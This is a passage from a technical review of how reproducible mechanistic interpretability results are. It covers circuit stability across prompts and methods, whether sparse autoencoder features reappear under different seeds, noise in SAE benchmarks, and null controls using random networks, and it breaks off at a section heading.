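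| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Corrupted prompt | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 20% |

All 16 connections in the second circuit are also in the first, so its index of 0.571 comes only from the difference in size. The last circuit is a more serious case, because it performs as well as the typical one but shares only three connections with it. A paper that reported either circuit with its circuit error would give readers no reason to expect the other. Neither has to be a mistake, since the XOR experiments showed that several circuits can fit a network equally well.

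The results for IOI are weaker evidence. One pair of settings gave circuits that shared only one connection, but all the IOI circuits in this comparison had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full network on 69 to 82% of prompts. Inaccurate circuits may differ for many reasons, so their instability is not a good guide to how stable an accurate circuit would be.

In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also corrupted prompts by adding random noise, with strengths from 0.01 to 5, to the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input words). Different strengths gave different circuits, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at around 0.2. Researchers who write only "we added Gaussian noise" therefore omit a number that changes the result.

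### Overlap between methods and between tasks

A circuit can be stable without being informative about the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, made up of the top 10% of components. A task's circuit contained the components that appeared in the circuits of at least half its prompts.

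The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit under EAP-IG when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were single MLP neurons. Average coverage for heads and MLP blocks fell to 38.5% when Li and Subramani set a stricter cut-off that required a component to appear for every prompt.

They then tested whether each circuit was specific to its task. When circuits were made of heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. When they were made of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. The same network therefore appears to have stable but general circuits when the units are heads and MLP blocks, and specific but unstable ones when the units are neurons.

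Much of the stability in the Gemma models comes from their architecture. Each has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, of which only 26 are MLP blocks. The top 10% is 24 units, and under EAP-IG almost all of these were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least 0.85 even for unrelated tasks.

The choice of search method had a larger effect on the circuit than the choice of task. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with relevance patching (RelP), which resembles EAP but calculates the gradient under different rules. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. The measured importance of the circuit also depended on the method. Ablating an EAP-IG circuit removed 56% more of the model's original accuracy than ablating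 a random set of the same size and type, compared with 11% more for RelP.

The choice of ablation method made less difference in this study. When Li and Subramani ablated with averages instead of zeros, the accuracy losses for heads and MLP blocks correlated at 0.97 with those from zero ablation, and the 56% became 59%. This is compatible with the results of Miller and colleagues, who ablated everything outside the circuit and measured how much behaviour survived. Li and Subramani ablated the circuit itself and counted wrong answers, which is probably less sensitive to small changes in the logits. Their results still show that a conclusion can be robust to one setting and depend heavily on another.

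### Noise or a real difference between prompts

Two circuits found on different prompts may differ because the search is noisy or because the network processes the prompts differently. More data and better estimates reduce the noise, but they cannot remove differences in how the network processes the prompts. Averaging over those differences produces a circuit that may describe none of the prompts well.

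Méloux and colleagues separated the variation caused by the prompts from the variation caused by the approximation by patching every connection in GPT-2 small on every prompt, which gives exact effects. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. Because the effects are exact, this spread comes from the prompts and their corrupted versions. With EAP, which approximates the effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The approximation therefore increases the variation relative to the mean, partly because EAP underestimates the mean by more than it underestimates the standard deviation.

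Variation that follows the structure of the prompts is harder to attribute to noise. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each IOI prompt from a single run of the network. Their method, ACC++, starts with a head that attends to a particular token and looks for the signals from earlier components that made it do so. It removes these signals, strongest first, until the attention falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the heads that sent those signals.

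They used 15 wordings, each with the recipient's name either first or second, and grouped the circuits by Jaccard distance, which is one minus the Jaccard index. They counted a connection as shared only if it also carried the same signal. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean groups according to name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording. They used the same method, ACC++, on both models, so the method alone is unlikely to have produced the split by name order.

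The two groups in GPT-2 small share many components. One of the main copying heads appears in both but receives very different signals in each. If the recipient comes second, as Kelly does in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden", four earlier heads mark the name as the second item of a pair. If the recipient comes first, the copying head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. Comparing only the lists of components would miss this difference. The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the grouping, because a language model wrote and judged them. Also, only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether their descriptions fitted.

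This may help to explain why Miller and colleagues found that the original IOI circuit scored consistently higher when the recipient came second. If the network uses somewhat different signals for the two orders, a single circuit could fit one better than the other, and the overall score would depend on the mix of prompts. Nobody has tested this link directly. ACC++ also has its own settings, including an attention threshold that Franco and colleagues chose by a rule of thumb. Its IOI circuits in GPT-2 small averaged 85 components, compared with 205 for the previous version of the method.

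Using SAE features in Gemma 2, Li and Subramani found another sign that the details differ between IOI prompts. Ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features made the correct name at least 100,000 times less probable. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary from prompt to prompt. But the comparison is uneven, because each prompt's own set contained roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features, several times as many as the shared set.

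Rai and colleagues tested whether circuits transfer between variants of the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentence, and found a circuit for each using 600 prompts and the top 5% of connections. They ran each circuit on the other variants of its task. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than a noise allowance, estimated by resampling the test prompts.

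| Result for a pair of variants | Pairs, of 136 | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

The largest failures are well beyond sampling noise. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. A circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. For closer cases, the allowance for noise may be too small, because resampling the test prompts leaves the circuit fixed and so omits the variation that Méloux and colleagues found when they repeated the search. Some of the 86 results in which transfer works in only one direction could therefore be noise, and the seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

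Overlap predicted transfer poorly. Pairs in which only one circuit worked had about the same Jaccard index as pairs in which both did. Two circuits can share most of their connections but differ in the few that matter, or differ in many connections that hardly affect the output. Overlap alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so running each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative.

A circuit can have a high faithfulness score even if it combines separate mechanisms for different tasks. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using an equal mix of addition and box questions. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit found using only addition questions scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on boxes, and one found using only box questions scored 0.60 on boxes but 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections,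 15% were shared only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the box circuit and 28% with both. A reader who saw only the mixed circuit's two scores might conclude that addition and box questions share a mechanism.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their attribution scores, then searching for a separate circuit in each group. This separated the two variants in all seven cases where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than random grouping, so the method seems to detect large differences but miss subtle ones.

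### Settings needed to recompute a score

An outsider who has the network and wants to recompute a published faithfulness score needs the following:

- the exact version of the network, and any parts that stay intact throughout, such as the MLPs or the embeddings
- the full list of components or connections in the circuit, with token positions if the circuit uses them
- the test prompts, or the program that generates them with its word lists and seed
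- whether the test ablates whole components or single connections, and whether it does so at every position
- whether it ablates everything outside the circuit on the original prompts, or restores the circuit on corrupted ones
- the replacement value, the prompts it comes from and, for an average, how many prompts go into it and whether each template and position has its own
- the definition of $F$, including which answers it compares
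- the value of $F(\varnothing)$, or a statement that the score does not subtract it
- the order of averaging and the treatment of prompts on which the full network has almost no preference

Authors can cover the last two items by publishing $F(M)$, $F(C)$ and $F(\varnothing)$ for every prompt, so readers can calculate either average and see the spread. To find the circuit again, readers also need the prompts used in the search, the attribution method and its number of steps, the rule for combining scores across prompts, and the cut-off that set the circuit's size.

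## Whether sparse autoencoder results survive retraining

Circuits can change with the prompts and settings used to search for them. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also depend on its training run, because an SAE is a trained network. A researcher who reports a coffee feature has usually looked at a single SAE, as Ronge and colleagues did for each layer of Llama 3.1. Retraining the SAE on the same activations with a different seed might not produce that feature.

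### How to match the features of two SAEs

An SAE learns two directions for every feature. The encoder direction determines how active the feature is on a given input, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds to the reconstructed activation. Features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one SAE need not correspond to feature 12 in another. Researchers therefore compare the directions themselves by their cosine similarity:

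$$\cos(\mathbf{d}, \mathbf{d}') = \frac{\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{d}'}{\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{d}' \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Researchers then pair the features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and count the pairs that reach a threshold. The similarities below are invented for two SAEs with three features each.

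| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The best pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.15. Swapping the partners of A2 and A3 would lower the total to 1.97. The proportion of features that the two SAEs share falls from 100% at a threshold of 0.4 to 67% at 0.7 and 33% at 0.9.

Some researchers use a simpler rule and compare each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, even if another feature has the same neighbour. A3 would then be paired with B2 at 0.72, and all three features would match at a threshold of 0.7.

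### The share of features found under another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. Paulo and Belrose matched the features once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

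Training more SAEs reduced the number of unmatched features only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases, and its label accurately predicted when it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE was active on characters inside longer words, and their similarity was about 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have learned of the first feature.

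Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes SAE training as robust to the seed, based on a test with two seeds. In that test the seed determined both the initial weights and the sample of training data, whereas Paulo and Belrose varied only the weights, so reporting the number of seeds is not enough to show what was varied.

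Other studies also found higher shares. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs of equal size trained on GPT-2 small. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, varying only the SAEs' initial weights, and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other 95.

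| Study | Activations | Features per SAE | Directions compared, at 0.7 | Share found again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder | About 75% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small, residual stream | 768 to 98,304 | Decoder | 94% |

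These rows differ in too many ways to tell what causes the spread. The choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching probably isn't responsible, since Paulo and Belrose tried both and got nearly the same matches, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Requiring the encoder directions to agree as well makes the matching rule stricter. The type of SAE also matters. Leask and colleagues used ReLU SAEs, which penalize total activation to keep features inactive. Gerasimov and colleagues mainly used TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ most active features for each token.

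Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same layer with the same dictionary size. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
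| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less well. Allowing more active features in a TopK SAE improved the reconstruction and made the features less stable. But reconstruction quality does not fully determine stability. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, explained as much variance as the best TopK SAE but had a third as many unstable features.

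The share of features that match across training runs can also misrepresent how much of an SAE's activity is reproducible, because a few features can supply much of the activation. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. They also found features with nearly identical decoder directions within one dictionary. One-to-one matching can leave such a duplicate unmatched even though the other SAE contains its direction.

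A shared seed, by contrast, can make features look more universal than they are. Other researchers had matched features between neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team (personal communication) that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, and they think the matching probably depended on this.

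### Features that a smaller SAE lacks

Changing the dictionary size changes the features too. Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, one with 768 features and one with 1,536. For 657 (43%) of the larger SAE's features, no feature in the smaller SAE had a similarity of 0.7 or more. Only about 6% of features lacked a match between SAEs of equal size, so most of this difference comes from the size rather than the seed.

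Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 by adding features from the larger SAE to the smaller one, one at a time, and measuring the reconstruction error. Features below 0.7 tended to reduce the error because they added information the smaller SAE lacked. Features above 0.7 tended to increase it because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. When they repeated this with two Gemma Scope SAEs, the dividing line was at about 0.4, so a fixed threshold of 0.7 does not mean the same thing in every model.

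One of the missing features was active on the phrase "make sure". The closest features in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.589, compared with 0.293 for the larger SAE.

Some features in a larger dictionary are combinations of simpler ones, so enlarging a dictionary does more than add missing features. Suppose a small SAE has separate features for "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can have a single feature for "blue square", which lets it represent a blue square with one active feature instead of two but adds no information. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E.

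Leask and colleagues then gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is far from complete. They conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits their task. They studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

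### Whether more training data helps

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, examined how much data an SAE needs. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and matched the features to those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same rule as Paulo and Belrose. These are the results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Training activations | ReLU: features matched | BatchTopK: features matched |
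|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

BatchTopK is a form of TopK that fixes the number of active features per batch instead of per token. With 25 to 50 million activations, the reconstruction was already close to the reference, but most features had no match. A good reconstruction score is therefore little evidence that another training run would find the same features.

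This experiment varies the amount of training data, not the seed. Ghosh and colleagues do not report what share of features two SAEs trained on 500 million activations each would have in common, so it is unclear how close 29% is to the highest share one could expect. The SAEs may also have started from the same initial weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which would be very unlikely with unrelated initial weights, since each dictionary has at least 16,384 features. Shared initial weights would make matches easier to find, so SAEs trained from different seeds could have a lower share of features in common.

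The threshold of 0.7, on the other hand, may undercount matches. It is well above the 0.4 that Leask and colleagues found appropriate for the same model and layer, so some of the unmatched features may do the same job as a feature in the reference.

The paper also leaves unclear whether the SAEs trained on less data were trained for fewer steps. It states that all the SAEs had the same number of optimisation steps and that each activation was used once. With a fixed batch size these statements conflict, because 5 million activations fill only a hundredth as many batches as 500 million.

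Gerasimov and colleagues varied the seed and trained on datasets of 10 million to 10 billion tokens. With more data, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable features kept rising slowly. Even 10 billion tokens did not make every feature reproducible. A theoretical analysis by Ghosh and colleagues suggests why. They prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually learn the same features, but only if all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features. If several different dictionaries are equally good, more data cannot determine which one an SAE learns.

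### Features that vary within a stable space

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that unstable features may come from a region of activation space that the network uses consistently but that each SAE divides into directions differently. Two people can likewise describe the same flat surface with different pairs of axes.

One experiment tested retraining on artificial data, where the true features were known. The data had 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

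In GPT-2, the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions really uses, was 59 to 65% of the number available, compared with about 80% for stable features. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also described another SAE's unstable features well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one SAE worked almost equally well on others.

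This supports the idea of a shared region, but the region spans 60% of the available dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture, on average, 60% of the squared length of any direction, so overlap between two subspaces that large is less informative than overlap between two planes. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results do not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

The unstable features also mattered less to the network. They responded more often to fragments of words and were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. To compensate for the lower activity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. That is reassuring for claims about an SAE as a whole, but less so for claims about rare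 behaviour, because a feature can matter a lot on a few inputs and hardly change the average.

Researchers can also use the variation between seeds to build a better dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the ones most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the resulting SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had more stable features. The method requires several training runs, and the result does not show that a single run could produce equally stable features without worse reconstruction.

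### How reliable the benchmarks are

Researchers who propose a new type of SAE usually support it with benchmark scores, often from a suite called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of its evaluations:

- **Sparse probing** tests whether one or a few features are enough to classify texts, for example by language.
- **Sae-probes** does the same with 113 datasets instead of 5.
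- **Automatic interpretation** has one language model label a feature and another use the label to predict when the feature is active.
- **RAVEL** tests whether changing some features alters one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, but leaves other facts alone.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** tests whether ablating features linked to gender, for example, removes gender bias from a classifier of professions.
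- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** tests whether ablating the features for one class harms only the classifier for that class.

Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one fixed SAE, changing only the seed of the evaluation. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs evaluated once each must differ by at least

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

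for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. The factor $t_{0.025,\,4}$, about 2.78, allows for having estimated $s$ from only five runs.

| Evaluation | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentanglement score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
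| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On TPP with 50 features, an SAE would need almost twice the average score before a single comparison could show that it was better.

These thresholds cover only noise in the evaluation. To include differences between training runs, Chanin trained four variants of one type of SAE with three seeds each. The differences between variants clearly exceeded the variation between seeds and between stages of training on only 7 of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On sparse probing with one feature, a different variant scored highest with each of the three seeds, so a researcher who trained each variant once could have reported any of those three as the best.

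A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) scores with 50 or more features fell as the SAEs trained, which would suggest that training made them worse. On artificial data, 11 of 35 trained SAEs ranked above a perfect SAE on spurious correlation removal (SCR). Chanin recommends using neither metric. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automatic interpretation gave nearly the same scores after Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions, so these three metrics evaluate only when features are active, not what they contribute.

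Ghosh and colleagues used the same model and layer, so their results can be compared with these thresholds. They compared choosing training activations at random with choosing ones that lie far apart, and concluded that the second method often improves automatic interpretation. They trained ReLU SAEs with 16,384 features under six sparsity penalties. The two weakest penalties, each tried with three amounts of data, give six comparisons between the selection methods. The differences in automatic interpretation were between 0 and 0.014, all below Chanin's threshold of 0.016. In sparse probing with one feature, five of the six differences were below the threshold of 0.035. The RAVEL differences, from 0.009 to 0.031, were all above the threshold of 0.004 and favoured random selection.

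The thresholds are approximate because Chanin measured them on a larger SAE of a different type. Based on scores from a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features, the threshold for automatic interpretation is about 0.012, and one of the six differences exceeds it. Ghosh and colleagues also found higher interpretation scores in 79% of comparisons across all their models and settings. This consistency is better evidence than any single difference, though training with several seeds would make it stronger.

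### What a feature can show without being unique

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and Leask and colleagues likewise write that SAEs may still be useful tools. Two SAEs can divide the same activations into different features and both be useful.

This is a good defence of claims about what a particular feature does. If strengthening a feature makes a model write about coffee, that result holds even if another SAE lacks the feature. The same is true of a feature that accurately detects toxic text in new examples. Anyone can check these claims with the published SAE.

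The defence does not help with claims about which features a model has. The number of deception features found in a model depends on the SAE's seed and dictionary size, and so does whether one broad concept "splits" into exactly three narrower ones. Claims that a feature is absent are the most vulnerable to this problem. Paulo and Belrose describe the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. But a feature missing from one SAE may appear in another, so failing to find a deception feature is weak evidence that the model does not represent deception.

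If a feature reappears under many seeds, it is more plausible that the network itself uses that feature as a unit, especially since Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable features in SAEs trained on a random network. But SAEs of the same type and size could all combine "blue" and "square" into the same feature, so a stable feature is not necessarily a basic one.

### What an SAE paper needs to report

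An outsider who wants to know whether a feature or a score would survive retraining needs the following:

- the number of training seeds, and whether the seed sets the initial weights, the choice and order of the data, or both
- the model, the layer and the type of SAE
- the dictionary size, and any other sizes the researchers tried
- the average number of active features per token, along with the reconstruction quality
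- the dataset, the number of activations, how the researchers selected them, and the number of training steps
- the matching rule, including which directions it compares, whether it pairs features one to one, and the share matched at several thresholds
- how often each feature named in the paper reappears under other seeds
- the spread of benchmark scores across training seeds, reported separately from the spread across evaluation seeds

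The extra training runs are practical for smaller models. Each of the twelve SAEs in Chanin's comparison took about three hours to train on one high-end GPU. Retraining an SAE with tens of millions of features, like Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet, takes far more compute. Researchers who can train only one SAE can still publish its seed and state that their features come from a single SAE.

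## Controls on random networks and shuffled data

A feature or circuit can reappear under every seed because of a flaw in the analysis rather than anything the network learned. Researchers can check for this with a null control, in which they run the same analysis where the claimed mechanism cannot exist. If the result also appears there, it is not evidence for the mechanism.

The best-known example comes from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity significantly predicted the emotional content of the pictures. Because the salmon was dead, the fault had to be in the analysis, which tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

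*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. In interpretability, that system is usually a network with random weights, and researchers can make as many of these as they need.

### Saliency maps

An early use of this control tested saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working from the output back toward the input, and compared the maps before and after.

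| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | The map hardly changes |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The map looks similar, but its positive and negative values are scrambled |

With the methods in the last row, a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. But the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomization fell to about zero almost immediately when it was computed with signs included. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like some saliency maps.

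A second test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient and GradCAM maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

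Later work found that the outcome depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. A likely reason is that a map of an image with only one object highlights that object whatever the network has learned, so the original test was unlikely to tell the networks apart. A failed control can therefore be due to the test data as well as the method.

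### A random language model that predicts sentiment

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the salmon experiment on a BERT language model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then checked the main directions of variation in each layer for correlation with the review's sentiment. Some correlations were nominally significant (p < 0.05), and a probe trained on the activations predicted sentiment better than chance.

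The correlations are a statistical accident, since about one test in twenty passes this threshold by luck. The researchers left out the usual correction for the number of tests to show what an uncorrected analysis returns. They do not expect the correlations to remain significant after correction, but the probe's result would. The paper describes the harder cases as effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network.

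### Why a random network still carries information

A random network does process its input, unlike the dead salmon, which could not process the photographs. Each token enters the network as an embedding vector. A random embedding for "terrible" has no meaning, but it is the same every time and differs from the one for "wonderful". The embedding also remains part of the residual stream, even after many random layers. Averaging the residual stream over a sentence's tokens therefore gives a rough record of its words, and a probe can learn from labelled examples which words go with bad reviews.

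Much the same argument applies to SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, consider an activation $x = Dz$, where $z$ records which few concepts are present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. If a layer multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

A random network may change only the directions of the few concepts present in its input, so an SAE may still be able to find them. Random networks may also create sparse structure that the input lacks. When Heap and colleagues passed plain Gaussian noise through a small untrained network, SAEs could represent the output almost as sparsely as when the input had real sparse structure. They leave open which of these effects matters more in language models.

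A positive result on a random network does not always discredit a method. If a paper claims only that sentiment can be read from a layer, the claim may also be true of the random network. If it claims that the network learned to compute sentiment there, the method has to get better results on the trained network than on the random one.

### Testing against random networks

Suppose a probe reaches 78% accuracy on a trained network and averages 70% on random networks of the same architecture, where guessing would give 50%. The probe beats chance by 28 points, but 20 of those points don't require training the network. Only the remaining 8 points are evidence that the network learned something.

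Whether those 8 points could be luck depends on how much the random networks vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a Monte Carlo test, in which the researcher repeats the whole analysis on $B$ random networks, training a new probe for each, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null results at least as large as the observed one}}{B + 1}.$$

The added ones account for the trained network's own result. If that result were drawn from the same population as the controls, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would rank first with probability $1/(B+1)$.

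| Random networks reaching 78%, of 20 | p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/21 = 0.048 |
| 1 | 2/21 = 0.095 |
| 3 | 4/21 = 0.190 |

Twenty runs with random networks are just enough for a p-value below 0.05, provided that no random network does as well as the trained one. With 100 runs, up to four random networks can do as well. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of a BERT model and applies the simplest correction for multiple tests needs at least 239 runs. The paper states that no "dead salmon", or false results, can remain after a test against fully random networks. That is slightly too strong, because a 5% threshold still lets through up to one in twenty false results.

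The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

| Task | Network | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences | BERT | Every layer is better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences | BERT | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are better |
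| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | Even the embeddings are much better | The final layers are better |

The test in the first row used only one simple probe on averaged activations. It did not find a difference, but the trained model's advantage was growing in the later layers, so the result does not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment.

For the place names, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and the random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers improved on the embeddings only slightly. If a paper reported only the final layer's score, readers could conclude that the layers had produced a map that was mostly in the embeddings.

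### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of each. One version was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either keeping the trained embeddings or replacing them too. They also ran the trained model with a new random embedding for every occurrence of a token, to check that the scores could fall.

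They scored 100 features from each SAE by automatic interpretation. A language model was given a feature's label and judged whether marks in a text showed where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while scores with the inconsistent embeddings were close to chance. Reconstruction quality was broadly similar too. In the smallest model, the randomised networks scored relatively low. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

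The trained and randomised networks had different features. A typical feature from a randomised network was active on the word "small", and its label mentioned adjectives describing size. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained networks but not in the randomised ones. Only the trained network had features that were active on many different tokens and had accurate labels. The control therefore exposed a weakness in the score, which can be high even when features respond only to single words.

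The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and its new title attributes the result to the metrics. Heap and colleagues state that they are not claiming SAEs find nothing more in trained networks. They also accept that an SAE might faithfully describe the simple computation that a random network performs. Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable features in SAEs trained on a random network. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs found much more structure in the trained ones, and they suggest that language is a special case because many concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words.

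### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

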